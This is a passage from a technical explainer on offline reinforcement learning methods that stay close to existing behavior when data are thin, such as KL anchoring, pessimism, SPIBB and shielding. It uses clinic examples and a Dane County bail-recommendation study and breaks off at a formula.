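# Deferring to existing behavior where evidence is thin: what it protects and what it preserves

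## Three ways to defer: copying, penalizing distance, and assuming the worst

Systems that learn to recommend treatments, advise judges or write text usually start from existing behavior, and many training methods keep to that behavior where the data give too little reason to change it. For example, a clinic might have 2,000 records of its usual treatment, with a 60 percent recovery rate, and three records of an alternative, with all three patients recovering. The alternative has the higher average, but few doctors would change the whole clinic's practice because of three patients. A learning method needs a rule that similarly prevents it from switching on so little evidence.

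Such problems belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; the clinic's policy gives the alternative to about 3 patients in 2,000. A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, here 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. If treatment runs over several visits, the total includes all of them, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *behavior policy* is the one that produced the records, and the *incumbent* is the existing policy that a method defers to. In the clinic they are the same policy, but they would differ if the records came from another hospital.

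An offline reinforcement learning system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions to see what happens. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses medicine as an example. A partly trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients, so the system has only the histories of real patients and the choices their physicians made. To do better than those physicians, it has to estimate what would have happened if they had done things they rarely or never did.

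How well a candidate policy can be evaluated from existing data depends on *coverage*, or how often the data contain each situation and action. An action that never appears is outside the support of the data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) express coverage as the probability that the candidate policy gives an action divided by the probability that the behavior policy gave it. For a simple estimator that reweights recorded outcomes, the number of records needed grows in proportion to this ratio. The ratios multiply over successive decisions, so a ratio of 2 at each of ten visits means 1,024 times as many records are needed.

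### Overestimation from thin data

A treatment that works half the time has a one in eight chance of curing all three patients who try it. If the clinic had tried ten such treatments on three patients each, the chance of at least one perfect record would be about 74 percent, and a method that picks the highest average would pick a treatment with a perfect record if there was one. Because this method favors treatments that got lucky, the winner's estimate tends to be too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

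Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give an extreme example in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Of 1,000 actions, one succeeds 99 percent of the time and has 10,000 records. Each of the others succeeds 1 percent of the time and has a single record. Almost certainly, at least one of the 999 bad actions succeeded on its only trial and so has a perfect average, while the good action failed at least once in its 10,000 trials. Choosing the action with the highest average then means choosing one that almost always fails, despite abundant data on the good one.

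They also prove that a decision-maker who optimizes an estimate in place of the true value loses at most the sum of two terms. The first stays small as long as at least one good option is not badly undervalued. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single large overestimate can ruin the choice. This holds even when the learner stores every value exactly in a table, so a better neural network would not fix the problem.

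Overestimates also accumulate over sequences of decisions. Many algorithms estimate an action's value from the estimated value of the next action, so an overestimate at one step raises the estimate at the step before. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this accumulation, which starts with actions poorly covered by the data, as a central difficulty of the field.

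### Three forms of deference

The most literal remedy is to copy the incumbent. The method counts how often each action occurs in each situation, and where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy keeps the incumbent's probability for that action. Optimization can change only how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presents an algorithm that uses this fallback and has a formal guarantee. With a threshold of 50, the clinic would keep giving the alternative to 3 patients in 2,000.

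A distance penalty, or *anchor*, does not require counts. It is subtracted from each candidate policy's estimated reward, and it grows as the policy departs from the existing probabilities. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes constraints of this general kind as the most widely adopted remedy in offline learning, but notes that their success depends heavily on their strength. Developers of language models use the same method when they train a model on rewards. They keep a frozen *reference model* and penalize the model in training for moving away from it.

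Pessimism scores each option by a low estimate of its value, using a formula that doesn't refer to the incumbent. Jiang and Xie show the principle with confidence intervals. By a standard inequality, the true average of n outcomes between 0 and 1 is within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.03 for the usual treatment's 2,000 records and 0.78 for the alternative's three. The low estimates are 0.57 and 0.22, so the clinic keeps the usual treatment. If it had given the alternative to 100 patients and 80 had recovered, the low estimate would be 0.66 and the clinic would switch.

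In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang point out that this reverses the sign of a familiar device. Algorithms that are free to experiment add a bonus for uncertainty so that they try what they do not know. With a penalty instead, when the confidence intervals hold, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most the gap between the best action's true value and the low estimate of that value, so errors about the other actions do not affect this bound.

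Pessimism favors whatever the data cover well, so it defers to the incumbent only if the incumbent produced the data. It is also not always the best rule. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies single choices in which the behavior policy already takes the best action more than half the time. In this setting, the expected loss from picking the most frequent action falls exponentially with the number of records, while the paper's bound for the pessimistic rule falls only as one over the square root of that number. Imitation is therefore the better rule here, provided one knows beforehand that the most common action is the best.

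### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The usual measure of distance in language-model training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy and a reference it is

KL(new ‖ ref) = Σ new(a) × ln( new(a) / ref(a) ),

with the sum running over all actions a. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, because it is weighted by the new policy's probabilities. Suppose the reference chooses action A with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.01. A new policy that always chooses A is 0.01 nats from the reference, and one that always chooses B is 4.6 nats away. If the reference gave B probability zero, any use of B would make the divergence infinite. If the divergence were weighted by the reference's probabilities instead, dropping B altogether would make it infinite,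 however rare B was. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) gives KL(new ‖ ref) as the standard form for language models. This form penalizes a model only slightly for dropping things the reference rarely does, but heavily for taking up things the reference hardly ever does.

Training then seeks the policy with the highest

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ ref),

where β is the price of one nat. The solution has a closed form:

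new(a) = ref(a) × exp( r(a)/β ) / Z.

Here r(a) is the reward of action a, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Call the right-hand side the target. Writing out the divergence from the target instead of from the reference gives

KL(new ‖ target) = KL(new ‖ ref) − (average reward)/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging turns the training objective into β ln Z − β × KL(new ‖ target). The term β ln Z is the same for every new policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies agree, so the target is the unique best solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula from that single fact about KL. He notes that physicists know its form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

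Let B earn reward 1 and A earn 0. The formula multiplies the odds of B by exp(1/β), whatever they were before.

| β | Factor on the odds of B | New probability of B if the reference gives 0.01 | If it gives one in a million | If it gives zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.0000027 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.069 | 0.0000074 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 | 0.00015 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9955 | 0.022 | 0 |

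With β at 1, the better action's probability rises from 1 percent to under 3 percent. With β at 0.1, it gets almost all the probability, unless the reference made it very rare. An action that starts at probability zero stays there at any β above zero. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) helps explain this by treating the reference as a prior belief and the factor exp(r/β) as evidence, since no evidence can raise the probability of something the prior rules out. Language models give practically every word some probability above zero, so for them the one-in-a-million column shows the more realistic problem.

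### What changes as evidence grows

The KL penalty pulls the new policy toward existing behavior however much evidence there is, because its formula doesn't include the number of records. Suppose the clinic had a million records of B and knew its reward exactly. A count-based fallback, which acts only where evidence is thin, would have stopped restricting B long before, and the new policy could choose it every time. A pessimistic method's margin of doubt would have shrunk almost to nothing. The KL penalty with β at 1 would still hold the probability of choosing B at 0.027.

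Buckman and colleagues make the same distinction between penalties for uncertainty and penalties for distance. They tested both on a simulated agent crossing a small grid. As the dataset grew from one recorded step to 200,000, the method with an uncertainty penalty approached the best possible performance, but the method with a distance penalty did not. In their analysis, a distance penalty is an uncertainty penalty that uses the crudest possible measure of uncertainty, treating every departure from existing behavior as if nothing were known about it. They class baseline bootstrapping as a distance method, which fits poorly here because its rule stops restricting an action once the action's count in the data passes the threshold.

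Setting the penalized score as the goal can also hide how much reward is lost by staying close to existing behavior. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that chooses among a few actions with unknown rewards between 0 and 1, and measures how far it falls short of the best achievable penalized score. An algorithm can come very close to that score and still earn less than the highest achievable reward.

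Because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the number of observations, it is too weak in other places. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm "a very weak regularizer" because it lets the ratio between new and old probabilities become exponentially large. Moving B from 0.01 to certainty adds a penalty of 4.6 nats. Moving it from one in a million to certainty adds 13.8, only three times as much, although the ratio of new to old probability is ten thousand times as large. An estimated reward of 1 also has the same effect in the formula whether it is based on three patients or three million, so a penalty small enough to permit real improvement may also permit a change based on a lucky estimate. The danger is greatest where the reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want.

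Anchoring to existing behavior remains common partly because the alternatives are hard to build. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet compute a useful uncertainty estimate for the values a neural network predicts. Five years later, Jiang and Xie wrote that such estimates were still hard to get outside simple linear models, and that the usual shortcut for neural networks breaks the theoretical guarantee.

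More data relax a count-based rule only if they include the action in question. A million more records from a clinic that never gives the alternative treatment would not raise that treatment's count.

### Safe compared with what

Laroche and colleagues note that "safety" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, where it can also refer to interrupting a system or exploring a hazardous environment. In their work, and in most work on safe policy improvement, a new policy is safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its value is no lower than the incumbent policy's value minus a stated margin. This guarantee is useful in medicine, for example, where a treatment's results may take years to appear and a bad update could do harm all that time.

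The promise is only relative to the existing policy, which may be poor. If the usual treatment cures 60 percent of patients and a better policy would cure 85 percent, a new policy that cures 59 percent still counts as safe within a margin of one percentage point. Value is also an average, so a policy that helps many patients and harms a few can pass. It includes only the reward that someone chose to record, so unrecorded side effects are left out.

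An incumbent's fault can persist because the method prevents or discourages moving away from it. This is called *lock-in*, and its form depends on the kind of deference. Under count-based copying, a harmful action with two records keeps the probability it had. Under a KL penalty, its probability falls, but perhaps not far. For example, if the reference policy chooses equally often between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, then with β = 1 the new policy still takes the worse action 27 percent of the time, even when the data clearly show which is worse.

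## Copying the old policy where data are few

The best-known method with a count-based fallback is SPIBB, short for Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping. The "baseline" is the incumbent policy, and "bootstrapping" here means falling back on it. Laroche and colleagues had in mind systems that developers train once from stored records and then install on many devices they cannot patch quickly.

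### The rule, worked through for one state

The algorithm needs the incumbent's probabilities, a dataset and a threshold N that the user chooses. It then works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each situation, or *state*, and build a model of the environment from the averages in the data.
2. Mark every pair of state and action with fewer than N records as rare.
3. Starting from the incumbent, use the model to estimate what each action is worth if the current policy takes over afterwards.
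4. In each state, copy the incumbent's probability for every rare action, and give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues prove that this loop ends at the policy with the highest value under the model among those that copy the incumbent on rare pairs. Searching directly for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly for large problems. SPIBB gives up some optimality but runs about as fast as ordinary planning.

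Suppose a clinic gives patients of one kind treatment a with probability 0.1, b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.3. Only treatment a is rare in the records. Treatment b cures 50 percent of patients and c cures 60 percent. SPIBB keeps treatment a at 0.1, drops b to zero and raises c to 0.9.

The new policy raises the clinic's cure rate by six percentage points however well treatment a works. If a cures everyone, the rate rises from 58 to 64 percent, although giving a to every patient would cure them all. If a cures nobody, the rate rises from 48 to 54 percent, and one patient in ten still gets a useless treatment. The gain is the same because both policies give a equally often, so its effect cancels out of the comparison. Both the guarantee and the lock-in depend on this cancellation.

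The rule also changes nothing in a state unless at least two of its actions are well observed. If only c had passed the threshold, the rule would have had only c's own 0.3 to assign, and c would have kept it. The rarer an action is, the longer its probability stays fixed. With a threshold of 50, treatment a becomes well observed after about 500 patients of this kind, while a treatment that doctors give to 3 patients in 2,000 takes about 33,000 patients.

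Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but cannot raise it. The table compares the two versions for the same clinic.

| Treatment | Incumbent | SPIBB | Variant, if a looks worse than c | Variant, if a looks better than c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (rare) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The variant still converges, but it loses the guarantee of safe improvement. It acts on weak evidence when that evidence is unfavorable, so it would drop a after three failures in three patients, even if those failures were bad luck. If the clinic planned to collect new records and train again, the new records would then contain no evidence about a. Laroche and colleagues note that the variant, which otherwise gives better results, may not do so over such repeated rounds.

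### What the theorem promises, and how much data it needs

The safety theorem for SPIBB gives the margin in its guarantee of safe policy improvement, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

margin = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible return. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step from now relative to a reward today. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy performs than the incumbent in the model. A higher threshold shrinks the first term but freezes more actions, which tends to shrink the gain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) restates the theorem with the logarithm under the square root, as does the proof in the original appendix.

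The theorem assumes a finite list of states and actions, records that show the full state, and bounded rewards. The user must know the exact probabilities with which the incumbent chooses its actions. The incumbent must also have produced the data, according to a footnote to the proof.

That last condition matters because the new policy may reach some states more often than the old one did, so the effects of rare actions no longer cancel as simply as in the clinic. The proof groups each well-observed action with any rare actions that follow it, up to the next well-observed action, and treats the group as a single step. If the incumbent gathered the data, rare actions appear in these groups in the right proportions. N records of the first action are then enough to estimate the whole group's result, even though no rare action has enough records of its own.

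The theory requires a very large amount of data. Consider a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1, where the goal is a margin of 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.05. Under an earlier result, which SPIBB generalizes, a learner may optimize freely if each of the 100 state-action pairs has about 8.2 million visits. SPIBB does not require every pair to reach the threshold, but its formula has a larger constant and gives a threshold of about 32.8 million visits if one ignores the estimated gain.

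The experiments use thresholds of about 5 to 20. With N at 20, the first term of the margin is about 128, but every policy in the task scores between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at that setting. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found the same problem in a 25-state benchmark where a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. A meaningful guarantee required a threshold of about 2 million visits. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would have returned the incumbent unless the dataset held far more than 10 million observations.

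The proof therefore shows that the rule is sound in principle, but only experiments can justify using it with a threshold of 10.

### A good incumbent and a bad one

Laroche and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 on reaching the opposite corner, with a discount factor of 0.95. It moves in the chosen direction 75 percent of the time, slips to one side 20 percent of the time and goes backwards 5 percent of the time. The incumbent policy scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, equivalent to arriving after about 18 and 10 steps. The researchers repeated the experiment 100,000 times with datasets of 10 to 10,000 trips. They reported the average score over all runs and over the worst 1 percent, which shows how poor the results can be with an unlucky dataset.

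Plain learning, which uses the model's estimates as if they were exact, beat the incumbent on average but stayed well below the optimum. Its results did not improve steadily with more data, because it fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset. The incumbent takes some actions so rarely that thousands of trips may contain only one or two records of them. When a quarter of all moves do not go as intended, a single record can be badly misleading.

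SPIBB's average came close to the best of the methods tested. Its worst 1 percent of runs stayed at or above the incumbent's level, except that they fell slightly short with a low threshold and only 10 trips. The variant did a little better on both measures. A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions matched the variant's average, but only in a narrow range of settings. It worked well with a penalty of 0.003, but it behaved like plain learning at 0.002 and kept the agent away from the goal at 0.004. Even at the best setting, some of its runs on small datasets were catastrophic.

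The gridworld has one incumbent policy, of middling quality. To vary the quality, Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and four actions. They then built incumbents to match chosen levels of performance, on a scale where 0 is choosing actions at random and 1 is the best possible policy.

With an incumbent at 0.9, the leading methods had similar averages, but in the worst 1 percent of runs only SPIBB and its variant stayed near the incumbent's level, and even they did not always match it. Laroche and colleagues remark that a loss equal to half the distance between the incumbent and the optimum would still be a good result here. On their scale, that is a drop from 0.9 to 0.85.

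With an incumbent at 0.1, the ranking reversed. Plain learning and the penalty method had the best averages and were the safest. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, where it kept copying a policy hardly better than chance, and it caught up only as the data grew.

The bad incumbents here were easy to beat, and they were also highly random, so their data covered every action. A good incumbent mostly repeats the same actions and leaves few records of the others, which leads to lucky estimates. Another gridworld experiment helps separate the effect of coverage from that of the incumbent's quality. Laroche and colleagues kept the incumbent that scores 0.4 as the fallback but collected the data with a policy that chose actions at random. Plain learning then became safe once it had 100 trips, so broad coverage removed much of the danger even though the incumbent was no easier to beat.

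SPIBB still outperformed its competitors in that experiment, although the proof does not apply to such data. It was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 trips or fewer. The variant no longer outperformed the original. Its advantage had depended on the incumbent usually taking good actions more often than bad ones, which makes rarity a sign of a poor action. When data are collected at random, an action's rarity does not indicate its quality.

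Whether SPIBB's caution is worthwhile depends on how much better the best policy would be than the incumbent. Users can measure how well the incumbent performs but rarely know the size of that gap, which makes it hard to choose a method. They can, however, check beforehand how many records each action has. If every action has plenty, SPIBB rarely falls back on the incumbent and gives up little potential improvement.

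### Counting when no state occurs twice

Exact counts work for a grid with 25 squares. In a task with continuous positions and speeds, almost no state occurs twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Laroche and colleagues built a version for neural networks that uses pseudo-counts, where a record of the same action in a nearby state counts partially. They tested it on a simulated helicopter that has nine possible thrusts and receives a reward between −1 and 10 depending on where it ends up. The old policy was a partly trained network.

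Simão and colleagues later repeated the task with 1,000 datasets for each algorithm and published the scores. The "1 percent level" in the table is the score that 99 percent of runs exceeded.

| Method | Average, 3,000 steps of data | 1 percent level | Average, 10,000 steps of data | 1 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| SPIBB | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
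| Penalty on rare actions | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Plain deep learning | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

Plain deep learning did far worse than the policy it was supposed to improve, even on average. In 2019 Laroche and colleagues tried the penalty method on this task with penalty settings up to 0.1 and reported no success. Simão and colleagues used a setting of 1 for the larger dataset, and the penalty method's average came close to SPIBB's. Part of the original gap was therefore due to tuning, although the difference in bad runs remained large.

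No theorem covers these results. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* proves its guarantee for problems whose states can be listed in a table, and the pseudo-counts depend on a hand-picked distance measure that happens to suit the helicopter task. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that standard methods of safe policy improvement, including SPIBB, do not consider learned representations. They take the list of states as given and estimate everything by counting.

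### An error budget in place of a threshold

A fixed threshold treats an action with 19 records as unknown and one with 20 as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(a) × |new(a) − old(a)| ≤ ε,

where e(a) is the uncertainty about action a and ε is the budget. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count, so an action with a hundred times as many records costs a tenth as much to change.

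In the clinic example, suppose the uncertainty is 1 for treatment a and 0.1 for b and c, with a budget of 0.2. Moving all of b's 0.6 probability to c uses 0.12 of the budget. If the few records of a suggest that it cures everyone, the rest of the budget allows a to rise from 0.1, where SPIBB would have kept it, to about 0.19, leaving c with 0.81.

This flexibility helped soft bootstrapping do better than SPIBB on random problems with a strong incumbent policy, both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. In Simão and colleagues' helicopter test with the larger dataset, soft bootstrapping averaged 3.54 and SPIBB averaged 3.34. Their 1 percent levels were 2.82 and 2.39, respectively.

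Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed that the method was provably safe. Their proof for the full algorithm assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a path. On average, the next state-action pair can be at most κ times as uncertain as the current one, where κ is less than 1/γ.

Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in a simple case. A starting state has one action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the start and there are four end states, each end state has about 25 visits, and its uncertainty is twice that of the start. In general, the uncertainty grows by a factor of at least √n. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption permits a factor of at most 1.05, but even two end states give 1.41. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems on which Nadjahi and colleagues had tested the method.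 For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of incumbent and dataset for which the assumption held throughout.

The flaw matters in practice because actions usually have several possible outcomes. The good test results still stand, but there is less reason to expect them elsewhere. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the incumbent in every state, judging both by the returns that followed each action in the data. With this condition they could prove a bound, and the repaired algorithm performed almost as well as the original.

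They then applied the bound to the waterfall task, where the old policy scores 29.5 and the best possible score is about 43. They chose settings that guaranteed a score of at least 21.5. With a million steps of data, the repaired algorithm reached 32.1 in its worst 1 percent of runs, or 35.4 with a sharper inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns. The guarantee held in every run by a wide margin, so Scholl and colleagues suspect the bounds are too loose.

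Their best-performing algorithm had no proof. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, so the policy can lower any action's probability freely, as in SPIBB's variant. On both their benchmarks, it had the best average and worst-case results of the SPIBB family, while the original SPIBB algorithms came last among the methods that restrict the policy. Methods that instead lower the estimated value of uncertain actions tended to have better average results but, when data were scarce, worse bad runs.

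### When nobody can write the incumbent down

SPIBB copies the existing policy's action probabilities where data are few, so it requires them as input. A company can supply them for its own software, but a hospital has records of what its doctors did and no formula for how they decide. Simão and colleagues therefore estimated the existing policy from the data, taking each action's probability in a state to be the share of visits to that state in which the action occurred.

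The guarantee survives with an extra term in the margin:

(2R/(1 − γ)) × √( (3 × S × A + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2T) ).

R is the largest reward, T is the number of complete histories in the data, and δ′ sets the additional chance of failure. With 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a largest reward of 1 and δ′ of 0.025, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 25 million histories. Raising the threshold N does not reduce the term. Simão and colleagues explain that some such term is necessary because, without it, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

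Another weakness is that SPIBB copies the probabilities of rare actions, and frequencies estimate those probabilities worst. Suppose doctors give a treatment to one patient in ten, and the records contain five patients of the relevant kind. There is an 8 percent chance that at least two of the five received it, and the new policy would then copy a probability of 0.4 or more.

The effect of estimating the incumbent policy, rather than knowing it, varied across experiments. On random problems, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated incumbent than with the true one, but its bad runs on small datasets were worse. On the helicopter task with 10,000 steps of data, a neural network that imitated the incumbent scored 1.88, against 2.27 for the incumbent itself. SPIBB scored 2.97 with this imitation and 3.34 with the true probabilities. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an imitated incumbent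 averaged 2.29, about the same as the incumbent, while soft bootstrapping did better at 2.48.

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) report a more serious loss in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. The old policy was a "careless" expert on a ten-by-ten grid, which acts perfectly except in a few states, where it usually takes the worst action. SPIBB's bad runs became clearly worse when it had to estimate this expert's action probabilities.

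### Changing a few decisions and leaving the rest

Sharma and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by never copying a probability. It looks for *decision points*, which are states where some action has at least N records and an estimated value no lower than the incumbent's average in that state. At each decision point, it picks the best of the actions that meet both conditions. In all other states, it defers to whoever was already making the decisions.

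For the clinic, this gives a different result from SPIBB. If treatment a cures nobody, the incumbent's average is 48 percent, so c qualifies and every patient gets it. The cure rate is then 60 percent, compared with 54 under SPIBB. If a cures everyone, the incumbent's average is 58 percent and c still qualifies. The cure rate is again 60 percent, which is below SPIBB's 64, and the clinic has given up its best treatment. We can be sure that c improves on the incumbent in both cases without knowing anything about a, because the method compares c's cure rate with the clinic's overall rate, and both are estimated from many records.

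Its guarantee is also tighter:

margin = (V/(1 − γ)) × √( (1/N) × ln(C/δ) ),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N records. The number of states no longer appears in the formula. For the same 25-state example, even if all 100 pairs qualify, a margin of 0.1 requires about 304,000 records for each pair the policy may switch to, roughly a hundredth of what SPIBB's formula gives. That is still far more than most datasets contain. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) looks for savings elsewhere, by using known structure in the problem so that the same number of records supports more changes.

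Sharma and colleagues also applied their method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, using a threshold of 50. It deferred to the doctors more than 95 percent of the time and was the only method compared whose estimated value exceeded that of the doctors' actual decisions. The estimate comes from reweighting past records, not from treating patients, so it is weak evidence of a medical benefit. Still, the method proposes few enough changes that a doctor can read through them and reject the ones that make no sense. A policy that shifts probabilities slightly in every state doesn't produce a short list of changes to review.

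### Taking unsafe actions out of the incumbent

SPIBB preserves an incumbent's rare but dangerous actions along with the harmless ones. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) points out that SPIBB depends on the fallback being safe but does not ensure that it is.

They correct the incumbent before copying it. The user labels some states as unsafe and others as targets, and specifies which transitions between states are possible, though not how likely they are. The method uses the data to compute a range for each transition's probability. For every action, it then calculates the chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the least favorable probabilities in those ranges and the safest choices afterwards. If this chance is too low, a *shield* removes the action. The method splits the incumbent's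 probability for that action equally among the remaining actions, and SPIBB starts from this corrected incumbent.

In the clinic, suppose treatment a can cause a dangerous reaction. The shield would remove a and split its probability of 0.1 between b and c, giving them 0.65 and 0.35. SPIBB would then move all the probability to c.

The shield reverses SPIBB's treatment of thin data for dangerous actions. With only three records of an action, the range of possible probabilities is so wide that disaster, if it is a possible outcome, is almost certain in the worst case. The shield then removes the action, even if it was in fact excellent. Lack of evidence therefore counts against the existing practice, but only where someone has identified a danger beforehand.

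Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks, including the waterfall task, a frozen lake with holes and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. With small datasets, the shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. With large datasets, the two mostly converged. The difference was greatest in the maze, where, at every dataset size, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run.

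The shield can also make a policy overly cautious. On the frozen lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they fell into the holes. On the random problems, where many actions carry some risk of ending in a trap, even the shielded policies scored slightly below zero at first, meaning they sometimes reached an unsafe state. If no action in a state meets the safety requirement, the method allows those that come closest.

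This also changes SPIBB's improvement guarantee, which now compares the new policy with the corrected version of the original policy. If the removed actions earned a lot of reward, the new policy may score below the original by more than the stated margin.

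## Revising a bail-recommendation rule in Dane County, Wisconsin

SPIBB can improve on an incumbent only in situations where at least two actions have enough records. Many official rules never produce records of a second action, because they always give the same answer for the same inputs. For example, a benefit may go to every household below an income limit and no others. With such a rule as the incumbent, a count-based fallback would copy it everywhere, however many records the agency collected.

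In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) looked for safe changes to a rule that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether newly arrested people should have to put up money to be released.

### The assessment and the trial

At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge either releases the arrested person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or sets *cash bail*, which the person must deposit with the court to get out. The law presumes arrested people innocent, so the judge has to weigh the risk of releasing them against the harm of jailing them needlessly.

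A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, helps with the bail decision. It uses the current charge, the person's age and their criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the person will miss a court date and one for the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also has a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime, which it raises at 4 points or more.

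| Risk factor | Points toward the violence flag |
|---|---|
| Current violent offense, age over 20 | 2 |
| Current violent offense, age 20 or under | 3 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| One or two prior violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | 2 |

A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offense while another charge is pending has 3 points and no flag. An old conviction for a minor offense would add a fourth point and trigger the flag. The flag automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail with the strictest supervision, as do extradition and certain serious violent charges. For everyone else, a matrix combining the other two scores recommends a signature bond if both are below 5 and cash bail otherwise.

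The researchers ran a randomized trial in the hearings of a single judge. In 948 of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge received a sheet with the scores and recommendations. In the rest, the judge did not receive the sheet, though the case files contained enough information to work out the scores and recommendations. For each case, the researchers recorded the bail decision and whether the person later missed court, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime.

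### Why more cases would not help

The trial randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation, but not what the recommendation was. People with 5 points always had a flag, and people with 3 points never did. Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap*. It is the extreme case of poor coverage, in which the data contain no examples of any alternative to the incumbent's choice. Even a million more cases would not show what happens when people with 5 points don't have a flag.

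The usual methods of learning from records fail here. One method divides by the probability that the old rule would have taken a given action, which is zero for every change worth considering. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* points out that if an analyst sets 0/0 to zero to avoid this problem, the method returns the old rule, at least when the benefit of a good outcome outweighs the downside of the action.

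The other common method fits a statistical model to the observed outcomes and uses it to predict the missing ones. In the supplement, the researchers test this on simulated people with ten levels of risk, where the old rule acts on the upper five. Fitting a separate flexible curve to each half and extending it into the other led to policies much worse than the old rule. The researchers' own method improved on the old rule on average. Its shortfall from the best possible policy shrank as the sample grew from 500 to 2,000, but some would remain even with unlimited data, because the outcomes of the untried actions would still be unknown.

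### Bounding what nobody observed

Ben-Michael and colleagues used *partial identification*, which means working out the range of values an unknown quantity could have, given the data and some stated assumptions. Suppose 90 percent of flagged people with 5 points commit no violent offense. Without assumptions, the figure if the same people were not flagged could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If we assume that the effect of a recommendation changes only gradually from one point total to the next, outcomes for people with 3 points, who have no flag, can help narrow that range.

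The method then picks the rule with the best worst case relative to the old one:

new rule = the π that maximizes min over m of [ V(π, m) − V(old) ].

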